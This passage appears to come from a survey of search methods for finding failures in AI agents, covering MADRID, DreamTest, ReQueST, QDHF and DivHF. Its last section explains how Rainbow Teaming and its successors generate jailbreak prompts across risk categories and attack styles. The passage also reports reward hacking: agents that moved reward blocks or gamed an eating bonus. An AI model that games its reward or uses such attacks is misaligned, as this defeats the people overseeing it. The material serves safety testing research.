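Here $\theta$ is the starting position, $T$ is TiZero and $R$ is a reference team. $V^{\theta}(A, B)$ is team $A$'s average result against $B$ from that position, counting 1 if $A$ scores first, −1 if $B$ does and 0 if nobody does. Regret is the reference team's average result against TiZero minus TiZero's average result when it plays the same side against itself. If the reference team always scores first but nobody scores when TiZero plays itself, regret is 1. If the position is hopeless and both teams always concede, regret is 0. The maximum is 2, when the reference team always scores first and TiZero always concedes. True regret would compare TiZero with a perfect team, which nobody has, so MADRID estimates only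 a lower bound.

The reference teams were 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots included with the simulator. The descriptor was the ball's position, divided into 160 cells for each reference team, or 8,160 cells in all. Each trial lasted 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full game, and the search repeated each one four times. A run took about eight and a half days.

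Positions drawn at random gave an average regret just below zero, because TiZero is the better team in ordinary circumstances. A second baseline kept an archive but filled it only with fresh random positions. It matched MADRID at first and then fell behind, so modifying earlier finds helped. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID collected, a nominally weaker team outperformed TiZero. The search selected these positions because TiZero did badly in them, so the figure does not measure how often TiZero blunders in a match. With only four repetitions in a game that involves chance, some positions probably stayed in the archive because the reference team got lucky.

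Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the positions with the highest regret and described eleven weaknesses. TiZero's players passed to offside teammates and sometimes shot into their own goal for no apparent reason. They always sprinted, even when shooting. Three defenders failed to stop an opponent who ran slowly past them, and one player with the ball ran aimlessly back and forth. In several positions the whole team ran back to defend while the ball was near the other goal, leaving a single attacker without support. The simple bots most often exploited TiZero's hesitation before a shot.

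The search selected positions by their regret, and people identified the errors by watching clips, so nobody had to list an error such as "runs back and forth" beforehand. Samvelyan and colleagues do not report how many clips they watched to arrive at the eleven.

### Counting failures with only fifty runs

Running thousands of trials is impractical when each one requires a physical robot or a slow simulator. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each method only 50 simulator runs to confirm its predicted failures. They tested a self-parking car, a simulated humanoid that must stay upright, and DonkeyCar, a self-driving car on artificial roads.

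DreamTest also uses a surrogate, but a more detailed one than most. Earlier surrogates for such agents learned only which starting situations had ended in failure. DreamTest uses existing records of the agent's training to learn a world model, which predicts an episode step by step. It predicts what the agent will do in a new starting situation and how the surroundings will respond, repeats this several times, and combines the results into a failure score. The easiest way to use it is to score 3,000 random situations and run the agent in the 50 with the highest scores.

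How failures are counted matters as much as the model. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) grouped failed episodes by how they unfolded and counted the groups. Xu and colleagues later did the same, but also excluded every failure that was already in the training log. In one DonkeyCar experiment, a genetic search guided by DreamTest averaged 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33 of them were exact replays from the log. The remaining 3.8 covered only 1.1 groups on average. Ranking random situations with the same model found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups. The log was also partly out of date, since more than half of the recorded failures no longer occurred when the researchers reran parking situations with the finished agent.

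In its best configuration, DreamTest averaged 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for DonkeyCar. The best competing surrogates averaged 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. Random testing averaged fewer than one failure in parking and fewer than one in DonkeyCar. When the researchers sorted the failures into groups, DreamTest's generally covered more of the groups, whether there were 2, 40 or most numbers in between.

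DreamTest does not reward variety, so when it ranks random situations, any variety it finds comes from the random draw. In parking, INDAGO-NEXUS, an existing tool that searches for diverse failures, averaged 5.7. When so few runs are available, predicting failures accurately may help more than rewarding difference, but nobody has yet combined DreamTest with a quality-diversity archive to test this. Xu and colleagues caution that new situations and behavioral groups are only proxies for distinct faults.

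### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search like this may test the simulator as much as the robot. Bhatt and colleagues found that some of their early failures came from bugs. For example, a small error in the file describing the arm left the simulated arm unable to reach some packages that the real arm could reach. Any search that rewards failure will tend to find such errors, just as Feldt's aircraft controllers ended up exploiting a number that overflowed.

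Researchers can address the worry by checking failures one at a time. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced the stuck arm to one term in its cost function, removed the term, and saw the failure disappear. They also reproduced failures on a physical arm with a real joystick. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of the package scenarios with a person copying the simulated person's movements. These checks are convincing evidence that those failures can happen, but they don't show how often they would. Bhatt and colleagues note that a study in which people used the arm freely would need very many participants to encounter such rare cases. Checking each failure also takes time, so most failures in an archive will never be checked.

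A failure can also be an artifact of the simulated person. The arm stayed stuck at the wrong bottle partly because its simulated user pushed so gently. A real user would probably have pushed harder, so the fault would annoy users more than stop them, but it is still worth fixing. TiZero plays football only in a simulator, so the question there is whether the positions would ever arise in a match, since MADRID could scatter the players in ways that no real game would.

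Replaying failures found in a simulator cannot reveal failures that the simulator leaves out. Nikolaidis describes a kitchen robot whose user forgets to empty a pot of boiling water. The robot picks up the pot, stretches toward a distant stove, exceeds the limits of its motors and drops the pot. A simulator that ignored the weight of the water would show the robot setting the pot down safely every time.

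### Faults that somebody has already defined

People had decided in advance to measure the timeouts, crashes and goals in these experiments, but the search could still find new causes of these outcomes. For example, nobody knew that placing the bottles in a line would cause a timeout with a competent user. Using regret requires even less prior knowledge of possible faults, because it needs only the game's score and can expose any habit that worsens the score.

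Newer work also removes the need to choose descriptors by guessing which differences will matter. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It sorts environments by numerical representations taken from the model being tested. Within each cell, though, it still keeps the environment where the robot fails most often.

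So the objection holds for behavior that doesn't lower the score. Nearly every failure in these experiments broke a rule people already had, and people only needed to learn that it had happened. An arm that reached the right bottle quickly but swung past the user's face could drop out of the archive before anyone saw it, like the imagined delivery robot that cut across gardens.

Bhatt and colleagues also ran their search in reverse, looking for layouts in which the person and the arm finished quickly. In one of the best, the packages stood close together and the job took 31 seconds. At one point the arm assigned a probability of 0.8 to the wrong package. This caused little delay because the arm could start toward the packages whatever the person did, then switch to a different package once the person began work. Although the job was finished quickly, some people might not want to work beside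 an arm that reaches for the same package they do.

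## Asking people about behaviors during the search

Timing a robot arm cannot show that people dislike working beside one that reaches for their package. People have to say so, and in most searches they give their opinions only after the search has finished. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that collects people's opinions during the search. It generates behaviors that an agent might show, a person labels them, and the labels influence which behaviors it generates next.

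They illustrate the idea with the trolley problem, in which a train conductor can stay on the current track or switch to another. Suppose that in every recorded situation, either one of the tracks is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. A conductor who counts lives and one who refuses to kill one person to save several would then always make the same choices, so nobody could tell from the record which view a conductor holds. The conductor's choice with five people on the current track and one on the other would reveal it, even if that situation has never occurred.

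### Labels for events that have not happened

ReQueST works as follows:

1. The agent acts at random, and a world model, like the one in DreamTest, trains on the recordings.
2. An optimizer uses the world model to compose short imaginary episodes.
3. A person labels each step of an episode as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. A reward model, which predicts how the person would label any step, trains on all the labels collected so far.

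Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with the reward model's predictions. Once deployed, the agent tries out plans in the world model and follows the one with the highest predicted reward.

In each round, the optimizer composes one episode for each of four objectives. The last column of the table shows what each objective produced in a car racing game.

| Objective | What it looks for | Episode in the racing game |
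|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Behavior that the reward model is unsure how to label | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | Behavior that the reward model rates highly, perhaps wrongly | The car drives along the road and takes a turn |
| Low predicted reward | Behavior that the reward model considers unsafe | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty | Behavior unlike anything labeled so far | The car stands still |

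The reward model consists of four separately trained networks, and how much they disagree is the measure of uncertainty. The high-reward episodes are meant to expose exploits. If the model gives a high score to something bad, the person sees it and corrects the label before any agent acts on it.

The novelty of an imaginary episode $\tau$ is its average distance from the episodes that already have labels:

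$$\text{novelty}(\tau) = -\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{labeled } y}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{a \text{ in } \tau,\; b \text{ in } y}\; e^{-\lVert f(a)-f(b)\rVert}$$

Here $y$ is a labeled episode, $a$ and $b$ are single moments in the two episodes, and $f$ compresses each moment, such as a video frame, into a short list of numbers. Two identical moments contribute −1 to the average, moments one unit apart contribute −0.37, and moments three units apart contribute −0.05. The optimizer therefore gains a lot by moving away from a nearby labeled moment and almost nothing by moving further from a distant one. Novelty search gets a similar effect by counting only the nearest neighbors.

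An optimizer that pursued these objectives without restraint could produce episodes that make no sense to the person labeling them. ReQueST therefore adds a term for realism:

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

$J$ is whichever objective is in use, and $p(\tau)$ is the episode's probability under the world model. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts, from not at all at zero to the highest setting, where each moment has to follow from the previous one as the world model predicts. In the racing game, optimizing for novelty with $\lambda = 0$ sent the car toward the white void outside the map.

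The best weight on realism depended on the task. In the racing game, the reward model learned most from the most realistic episodes. A moderate weight worked best in a test with handwritten digits, and the weight had to be low in a navigation test. A search that stays with likely episodes will rarely show people an unlikely one, so it may miss behavior they haven't judged. But people can't usefully judge a scene they don't understand.

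### A trap the agent rarely visits

The navigation test took place on a flat square with a goal region toward the lower left and a trap toward the upper right. During training the agent started in the lower left corner, so it rarely came near the trap. In the final test it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap to reach the goal.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that collected feedback only on what the agent had done in the training environment. In one, the agent followed the current reward model, and in the other, it moved at random. Neither baseline learned to recognize any unsafe positions. Their agents fell into the trap 75% of the time and never reached the goal. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe position correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

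It also corrected a mistake in the reward model. The early labels came from a few demonstrations that started in the lower left corner and moved up and to the right into the goal, so the reward model predicted higher reward for going even further in that direction. The first high-reward episodes therefore ended in the upper right corner of the map. The user labeled them neutral, and later high-reward episodes reached the goal.

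Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the test was set up to favor ReQueST. They moved the starting point to check whether the reward model would work in unfamiliar situations. When they tested the reward models from the original starting point, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. The test also gave no weight to realism, so a question could be about any position on the map, even one the agent could not reach in one step. Another baseline, with questions about random positions across the whole map, also learned the task, though more slowly. Most of the advantage seems to have come from allowing questions about places the agent had not been. The four objectives mattered more in the racing game, where ReQueST clearly outperformed random episodes from the same world model.

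A program that knew the true rewards answered these questions instead of a person, so fatigue, misread images and changes of mind never affected the answers. Every verdict was also fixed before the search began. The experiment shows that a search can efficiently transfer a known standard to a reward model, including the parts that apply to rare situations, but it cannot show how people would respond to behavior for which they have no standard yet.

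### What the novelty questions added

Reddy and colleagues removed the objectives one at a time to find out how much each contributed. The results give little support to novelty as a rule for choosing questions. In navigation, removing novelty made no difference, while removing uncertainty hurt performance. In the racing game, removing the low-reward episodes hurt performance most, because cars seldom leave the road unless something steers them off it.

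The digit test used only uncertainty and novelty. The reward model had to classify handwritten digits from 0 to 4 after starting with examples of 5 to 9. Removing uncertainty made the results worse. Removing novelty made them worse at first but better once the user had answered enough questions. The images chosen for novelty were far from earlier ones by the formula but looked like grainy versions of the same few digits, so a reviewer would have learned nothing new from them.

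In navigation and racing, novelty was never the only objective, so its separate contribution is unknown. The episodes it produced may still have been useful in ways the scores did not capture. In navigation, they went to the corners of the map, and the labels confirmed that neither the goal nor the trap extended that far. Reddy and colleagues suggest that novelty helps most early on, before the reward model has learned enough for its uncertainty to be informative. They also propose combining objectives, for example by looking for episodes that are both novel and highly rated. That would be closer to quality-diversity search, but they did not test it.

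### Ten hours of drawing curves

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. The agent had to eat three apples in a simulated 3D arena, seen in first person. One apple lay behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe. In another, the distance between two red blocks set the agent's reward, so the agent could tamper with its reward by moving a block.

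Twenty contractors each explored the arena for eight hours, which provided 160 hours of experience for the world model. Judging the imaginary episodes took only ten hours. Under each clip, a contractor drew a curve whose height showed how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions. Of the next 200, half were generated to maximize reward and half to minimize it. Rahtz and colleagues did not generate any clips for novelty or uncertainty.

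In the arena without walls, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half its episodes. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Across the arena sizes, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all of them mistakes by contractors as they explored. In the version with the blocks, only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart to give itself a permanently high reward and barely touched the apples.

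The original labels of good, unsafe and neutral worked poorly here because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating anything. Agents trained on these labels barely managed to eat one apple. The curves worked better because people could also use them to give credit for getting closer to an apple. Even so, the agent's performance leveled off after about 250 curves, so more feedback of the same kind helped little.

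Several of the difficulties would affect any attempt to question people during a search:

- The work was extremely monotonous. Some contractors spent whole recordings standing idle or walking in a straight line, and during one round of feedback contractors reported mild motion sickness.
- Apples shimmered in and out of view in the imaginary clips, and long clips sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colors. The instructions told contractors to draw a value of zero if they could not tell what was happening, the same value as for an agent facing a wall. A strange behavior in a blurry clip thus got the same verdict as a dull one.
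- Contractors found it hard to judge distances consistently. To find bad curves, the researchers trained a small model on all of them and looked at the ones it fitted worst. This saves time, but a curve that fits badly could also record an unusual judgment that someone made with good reason.

Some agents also found an exploit that the contractors' curves could not have prevented. The curves rewarded being near an apple, so an agent could have collected reward by standing next to one forever. Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus for eating, which a program gave whenever the predicted reward rose high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. Some agents learned to trigger the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and looking back.

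In principle, a reviewer could have caught this before release by watching the finished agent in the learned simulator, but the simulator was not accurate enough over a whole episode. The researchers ended up choosing some settings by running agents in the arena itself, which they note a real-world developer could not do. They also note that the method depends on people recognizing unsafe behavior, so it may fail if a future system tampers in ways that people do not notice.

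Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, object that ReQueST makes a person wait while a slow optimizer generates each round of questions. In their method, DROPJ, a person plays the game inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and is free to crash the car. The program then cuts the recordings into short clips and shows them in pairs. The person says which clip is better and can add that the other one was unsafe. In experiments with real users, generating clips this way took far less computation than other methods and sometimes led to better driving. Preferences also worked better than other kinds of feedback.

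The saving has a drawback when the aim is to find behaviors that people have not yet judged, because the clips can contain only what the player thought of trying or did by accident. A person would be unlikely to think of walking on the elbows.

### Which of these is more like the first?

ReQueST measures novelty with a formula chosen without the user's input. The grainy digits show what can go wrong when a formula's measure of difference doesn't match a person's. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning the measure from people. Its coauthors include Lehman and Clune, who helped develop novelty search and MAP-Elites. In the method, QDHF, a person sees three solutions and says whether the second or the third is more like the first, without judging which is better.

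Suppose a reviewer watches three policies for the imagined delivery robot, A, B and C, and says that B is more like A than C is, because A and B both cross gardens. Training changes the descriptor from the robot's speed alone to half its speed plus half the number of seconds it spends in gardens.

| Policy | Speed (m/s) | Seconds in gardens | Descriptor before | Descriptor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
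| A | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| C | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Training adjusts the descriptor to reduce a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\bigl(0,\; m + D(A,B) - D(A,C)\bigr)$$

$D$ is the distance between two policies on the descriptor, and $m$ is a margin, here 1. Before training, A is 2 away from B but 0.5 away from C, so the penalty is 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5. After training, the distances are 1 and 2.75, and the penalty is zero. Policies that cross gardens now occupy their own part of the grid. One that delivers 68 parcels no longer competes with a sidewalk robot that delivers 70, so it stays in the archive and a reviewer can see it.

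This works only if the recorded data include the robot's time in gardens, since the descriptor can only combine what someone measured. The reviewer must also have seen a policy that crosses gardens. QDHF partly addresses this second condition by asking for comparisons in four rounds, at the start of the search and when it is 10%, 25% and 50% complete. The later comparisons use solutions from the growing archive, and after each round the search sorts its solutions again with the new descriptor. But the search could still discard a garden-crossing policy before anyone compares it.

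Ding and colleagues tested the method on a flat robot arm with ten joints and on a robot in a maze. The hand-made descriptor was the position of the arm's tip in the first task and the robot's final position in the second. A program answered the comparisons, 1,000 for the arm and 200 for the maze, by measuring which positions were closer. The main competitor, AURORA, uses no judgments and takes a compressed version of the recorded data as its descriptor. The table gives the percentage of the hand-made grid covered by everything the search found and by what remained in its archive at the end.

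| Descriptor | Arm, all finds | Arm, final archive | Maze, all finds | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 79.5 | 79.5 | 52.7 | 52.6 |
| Learned during the search (QDHF) | 77.3 | 59.9 | 51.3 | 27.2 |
| Learned once, before the search | 62.7 | 34.1 | 37.9 | 24.4 |
| AURORA, best of four versions | 63.2 | 20.3 | 46.7 | 23.7 |

QDHF nearly matched the hand-made descriptor when counting every solution found during the search. Ding and colleagues emphasize this result, which matters if the aim is to explore. But a reviewer would normally open the final archive, where QDHF's solutions covered only about half as much of the maze as the hand-made descriptor's did. Two robots that stopped in different places could share a cell in the learned grid, and the search then discarded one. Storing every solution would avoid this loss, and the solutions could be sorted again whenever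 the descriptor improved.

Errors in the answers also affected the archive more than the search. In the arm task, reversing 5% of the answers made little difference. Reversing 20% reduced the coverage of everything the search found to 70.6%, and that of the final archive to 37.9%. People comparing unfamiliar robot movements might well give that many wrong answers.

Ding and colleagues also used QDHF to make varied pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The similarity judgments came indirectly from people, through DreamSim, a model trained on human answers about 20,000 sets of three images. DreamSim supplied 10,000 predicted comparisons. For the prompt "an image of a bear in a national park", the search arranged its pictures from large bears to small ones along one axis and from rocky to green landscapes along the other. Nobody had specified either feature, so this is the paper's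 best evidence that similarity judgments can yield a descriptor, although size and scenery are unsurprising ways for pictures to differ.

Fifty people rated the finished pictures for each of 100 prompts. They found QDHF's set more diverse than the generator's ordinary output in 67% of cases and less diverse in 25%. They preferred QDHF's set in 58% of cases and the ordinary set in 32%. For an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most raters thought the QDHF set was more diverse, but more than half preferred the other one. QDHF did poorly on city centers, probably because DreamSim could not distinguish cityscapes as people would, and a search that relies on an AI judge will miss distinctions the judge has not learned.

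### Twenty-five thousand comparisons

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method, DivHF. Both groups released first versions in October 2023. DivHF also shows three solutions, but it asks which two are most alike and which two differ most. A network then learns a descriptor that makes these answers probable. Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated walking robots. As with the six-legged robot, the hand-made descriptor was the share of time that each foot touches the ground.

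A program again gave the answers, this time for 25,000 sets of three. On new sets, DivHF's learned descriptor picked both pairs correctly between 31% and 72% of the time, depending on the robot. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. QDHF's penalty, trained on the same answers, reached 31% to 61%, and a network that only compressed the data reached 17% to 37%. On the humanoid, DivHF and QDHF did about equally poorly.

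These differences only partly carried over to the search. Wang and colleagues scored each search by summing the performance of all its solutions on the hand-made grid. DivHF usually beat the compressed data, and it beat QDHF on three of the four robots. But the hand-made descriptor scored about two and a half times as high as DivHF on average. If an expert can say which features matter, asking them is much better than inferring the features from comparisons.

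It would also take less time. Wang and colleagues found that 10,000 sets could be too few, and they list the number of questions as a limitation. If every clip lasted five seconds, watching three clips for each of 25,000 questions would take 104 hours, while watching all 13,000 gaits in the six-legged robot's archive would take 18 hours. Learning a descriptor this way makes sense only if people can reuse it for many searches or if a few hundred comparisons are enough, as they were in the maze.

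### Verdicts and comparisons

Suppose a reviewer has time for one question about the robot in the garden. Labeling the behavior unsafe teaches the reward model to give it a low score, but the grid still treats it as a slightly worse sidewalk robot. If the reviewer says it resembles another robot that crosses a garden, the search learns to keep such robots apart from the rest, but not whether they are acceptable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also separates questions about similarity, which teach a system how to represent behavior, from feedback that teaches it a reward.

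Verdicts are a poor way to learn which differences matter. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *SIRL* with a robot arm that carries a mug past a laptop. A person may want the mug close to the table one day and high above it another, but the height matters on both days. In simulation, they trained one network on similarity comparisons and others on preferences, then used each as the starting point for learning new users' preferences. With 1,000 comparisons, the similarity network did best. The networks trained on preferences often did worse than an untrained one, apparently because they had learned features that only happened to correlate with what earlier users liked. With only 100 comparisons, though, the similarity network had no advantage in the arm task.

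Bobu and colleagues then asked ten real people both kinds of question. Each participant first answered 100 questions about which two of three arm movements were most alike, then received a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that the robot should stay above, and answered 100 questions about which of two movements was better. The network trained on everyone's similarity answers captured the mug's distance from the table and the laptop about twice as well as an untrained network, and it predicted people's preferences better. It worked about equally well for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of the training. This suggests that people with different preferences can share the work of identifying which differences between movements matter.

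The study was small, and most participants had technical backgrounds. Because the researchers told them beforehand that the two features of interest were distance from the table and distance from the laptop, the study does not show that comparisons can reveal features nobody has named. Some participants judged similarity differently when they changed the viewing angle, and some struggled when one movement resembled a second in height and a third in its distance from the laptop.

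Bobu and colleagues used similarity only to learn rewards. The arm movements were random variations on direct paths, and no search used the learned measure to look for new ones. More recent work has developed parts of such a combination separately:

- Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train language models with a bonus for novelty alongside a reward based on human preferences. The answers became more diverse without losing much quality, but a program decides what is novel.
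- *AutoQD* (2025) finds descriptors automatically and uses descriptors made by experts only to score the results.
- *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) automates the hunt for answers that a reward model overrates, which is the job of ReQueST's high-reward episodes. It rejects an earlier proposal to have human annotators find the disagreements as expensive and difficult.
- *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to exploit a reward model and another to detect the exploits, then withholds reward from answers that look like exploits.
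- *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) compares six kinds of feedback, all of them synthetic, and finds that reward models trained on several kinds together can do well but need more study.

DROPJ comes closest to collecting both kinds of information from real people. When a person rejects one of two clips as unsafe, that reason shows which difference between them mattered, and the program records a stronger preference. For example, it might record 1 for a clip preferred because the other was unsafe and 0.75 for a clip preferred for an ordinary reason. But the reasons come from a list fixed in advance, and DROPJ does not use them to look for different behavior.

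A full combination could start with a few hundred comparisons of random behaviors and learn a descriptor from them. A quality-diversity search would then fill a grid, people would judge one behavior from each cell, and new comparisons would improve the descriptor for the next round. Because the descriptor is learned from people's comparisons, the search could ignore differences that reviewers miss. For example, a cleaning robot that puts the mess in a bin and one that hides it under the rug both leave a tidy-looking room. A reviewer who sees only the room would call them alike, so both would land in the same cell and the search would keep the faster one, which is probably the one that hides the mess. One safeguard would be to store the discarded behaviors and sometimes show reviewers the two from the same cell whose recorded movements differ most.

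## Rainbow Teaming: a grid of adversarial prompts

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapts MAP-Elites to search for adversarial prompts, which are messages worded to make a chatbot give an answer that its training should prevent. The football study inspired this method. Foot sensors can measure where a robot's gait belongs in a grid, but no sensor can detect whether a message concerns fraud or whether the chatbot's answer is dangerous, so *Rainbow Teaming* uses language models to judge both.

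### Choosing the cell before writing the prompt

The grid has ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, self-harm, and violence and hate. Its other axis has ten attack styles, such as role play, slang and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. A language model writes some prompts to start with, and the search then repeats these steps:

1. The program draws a prompt from the archive at random and chooses a different cell as its destination, favoring cells whose current prompts work badly.
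2. A language model, the mutator, rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if it shares too much wording with the old one.
4. The target, which is the chatbot under test, answers the new prompt.
5. An AI judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the destination cell. The prompt that drew the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

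For example, a role-play prompt about burglary might become a prompt about fraud with many misspellings. The judge votes several times, with the two answers shown in both orders, so that their order does not decide the result. Samvelyan and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. A score also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt cannot score higher.

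With the six-legged robot, the program measured each gait and then looked up its cell. Rainbow Teaming picks the cell first and then instructs the mutator to write a prompt for it. This avoids classifier errors and keeps the mutator from skipping whole categories, but it makes coverage almost meaningless. An empty cell accepts the first prompt written for it even if the target refuses to answer, so a full grid shows only that the mutator has written 100 prompts. The attack success rate, which is the share of prompts in the archive that draw an unsafe answer, is a more useful measure.

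### Ninety-two percent

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Llama 2-chat 7B, and about as many against Llama 3-Instruct 8B, both of which Meta had trained to be safe. Against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, which had weaker defenses, 98% worked. GPT-4 was used to classify answers as safe or unsafe, and a safety classifier called Llama Guard gave similar results. Attacks on larger versions of Llama 2 also succeeded at least 90% of the time. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

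Two simplified versions of the search did worse than the full method against Llama 2-chat 7B. One ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cells. An attack that works for one kind of harm therefore seems to be a useful starting point for another, much as Mouret and Clune's best networks often descended from networks in distant parts of the grid.

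Samvelyan and colleagues measured the same effect when they used the method to find trivia questions that a small model got wrong. The search filled 97% of the cells when it built on earlier questions and 90% when it started from scratch each time. Building on earlier questions also made the results less repetitive.

### A full grid of near-copies

The risk categories overlap. A prompt about a con artist could count as fraud or as criminal planning, so one successful prompt, slightly reworded, might fill many cells. The filter in step 3 is meant to prevent this. When the researchers removed it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Self-BLEU measures how many short sequences of words the prompts share, and identical prompts would score 1. Without the filter, the search reused its most effective prompts across the grid.

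The repetitive archive has the higher success rate, but a reviewer who read it would see the same few faults repeatedly. The filter rejected about 24% of the rewritten prompts. It compares each prompt only with its parent, so near-copies of other prompts in the archive can still get in.

Near-copies also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Samvelyan and colleagues collected 1,500 prompts from 15 searches against Llama 2-chat 7B. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of these searches and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The success rate of the test prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. Then they ran a new search against the retrained model, and 39% of the prompts in its final archive worked. The test prompts probably had a lot in common with the training prompts, because both came from the same method and the same original model. The new search could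 find faults that the training had missed, so 39% is the better guide to how many remained.

### Checking the AI judges against people

People wrote the category lists and the examples that showed the mutator each attack style, but language models made every judgment during the search. To test whether the models could replace human judges, Samvelyan and colleagues compared human and model verdicts on 100 prompts and their answers. People agreed with one another 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time, and with Llama Guard 78% of the time.

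By these numbers, an AI judge is about as reliable as a second person. But a search runs for thousands of steps and keeps the answers its judge rates most unsafe, so its results are not a typical sample and may include answers that a model would rate unsafe but a person would not.

In a cybersecurity version of the search, human experts rejected some prompts that an automatic test had counted as successes. The grid combined ten kinds of cyberattack tactic with ten ranges of prompt length. The test, CyberSecEval, counted every prompt as a success against all four target models, which is unsurprising because the judge inside the search followed CyberSecEval's design. The experts evaluated one archive per model, 400 prompts in all. They accepted 94% and 92% of the prompts for the two smaller models and 80% for each of the two larger ones.

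The gap between two automatic judges can be even wider. In another test, the researchers aimed 1,000 prompts at 100 harmful requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench. Llama Guard counted 66 successful prompts, while the benchmark's own classifier counted eight. PAIR, an earlier automated method, had 14 successes according to Llama Guard and one according to the benchmark's classifier. Rainbow Teaming had more successes than PAIR under both classifiers, but how many it had depended mostly on the classifier.

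### More prompts per cell, and attackers that specialize

Rainbow Teaming keeps only one prompt per cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) instead keeps every prompt whose answer scores above a threshold. Comparing each new prompt with all the others in its cell would take too long, so an AI judge scores each answer separately. Against one target, Ministral 8B, the search stored about 10,400 prompts in 1,000 iterations.

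Dang and colleagues also ran Rainbow Teaming, with a success rate of 3% to 64%, depending on the target and the starting prompts. The best prompt in each RainbowPlus cell worked 66% to 97% of the time. Rainbow Teaming's lower figures here are compatible with the original 92%, because this experiment used different targets, half as many iterations, and a mutator with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. The results suggest that the original method needs a capable mutator and that RainbowPlus can work with a weaker one.

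The larger archive is harder to assess. Measured by word overlap, RainbowPlus prompts were generally about as varied as those of Rainbow Teaming, but Dang and colleagues compared only one prompt per cell because the calculation is slow. Their result therefore does not show how many of the 10,400 prompts are near-copies. At a minute per prompt, a reviewer could read a Rainbow Teaming archive in less than two hours but would need 174 hours for the RainbowPlus archive.

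Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, train models to write the attacks. Some of them had also worked on DivHF, the method that learns a descriptor from comparisons. A single trained attacker tends to settle into a few habits, so they train several and assign different attack styles to each. An attacker receives a risk category $c$ and a style $s$, writes a prompt $x$, and earns this reward:

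$$r(c, s, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[\,p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x, y)\,\bigr]$$

Here $y$ is the target's answer. AI judges estimate the probabilities that the answer belongs to the requested category, that the prompt has the requested style, and that the answer is unsafe. Suppose the style probability is 0.8 and the unsafe probability is 0.9. The reward is then 0.65 if the category probability is 0.9, but only 0.07 if it is 0.1. An attacker therefore gains little by repeating a successful attack in the wrong cell.

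The judges place each prompt after the attacker has written it, so coverage has its usual meaning again. The method filled 97% to 99% of the cells against three targets. The best earlier way of training attackers filled 75% to 81%, and plain reinforcement learning filled 58% to 66%. However, a cell counts as filled even if its prompt draws a fairly safe answer. The attackers also train against the same judges that later place and score their prompts, so some of the coverage may come from learning to write prompts that those judges mistake for a given style.

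Other researchers have applied the grid to new targets. *T-MAP* (2026) combines risk categories with attack styles to test agents that use tools, and its judge evaluates the whole sequence of actions instead of a single answer.

### What counts as a success

Studies that report an attack success rate often measure different things. In the main Rainbow Teaming experiment, the rate is the share of archived prompts that work. When Dang and colleagues tested RainbowPlus on 400 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, the rate was the share of requests for which at least one rewritten version worked. Neither rate measures how likely an ordinary user is to receive a harmful answer, because the search selects prompts that succeed.

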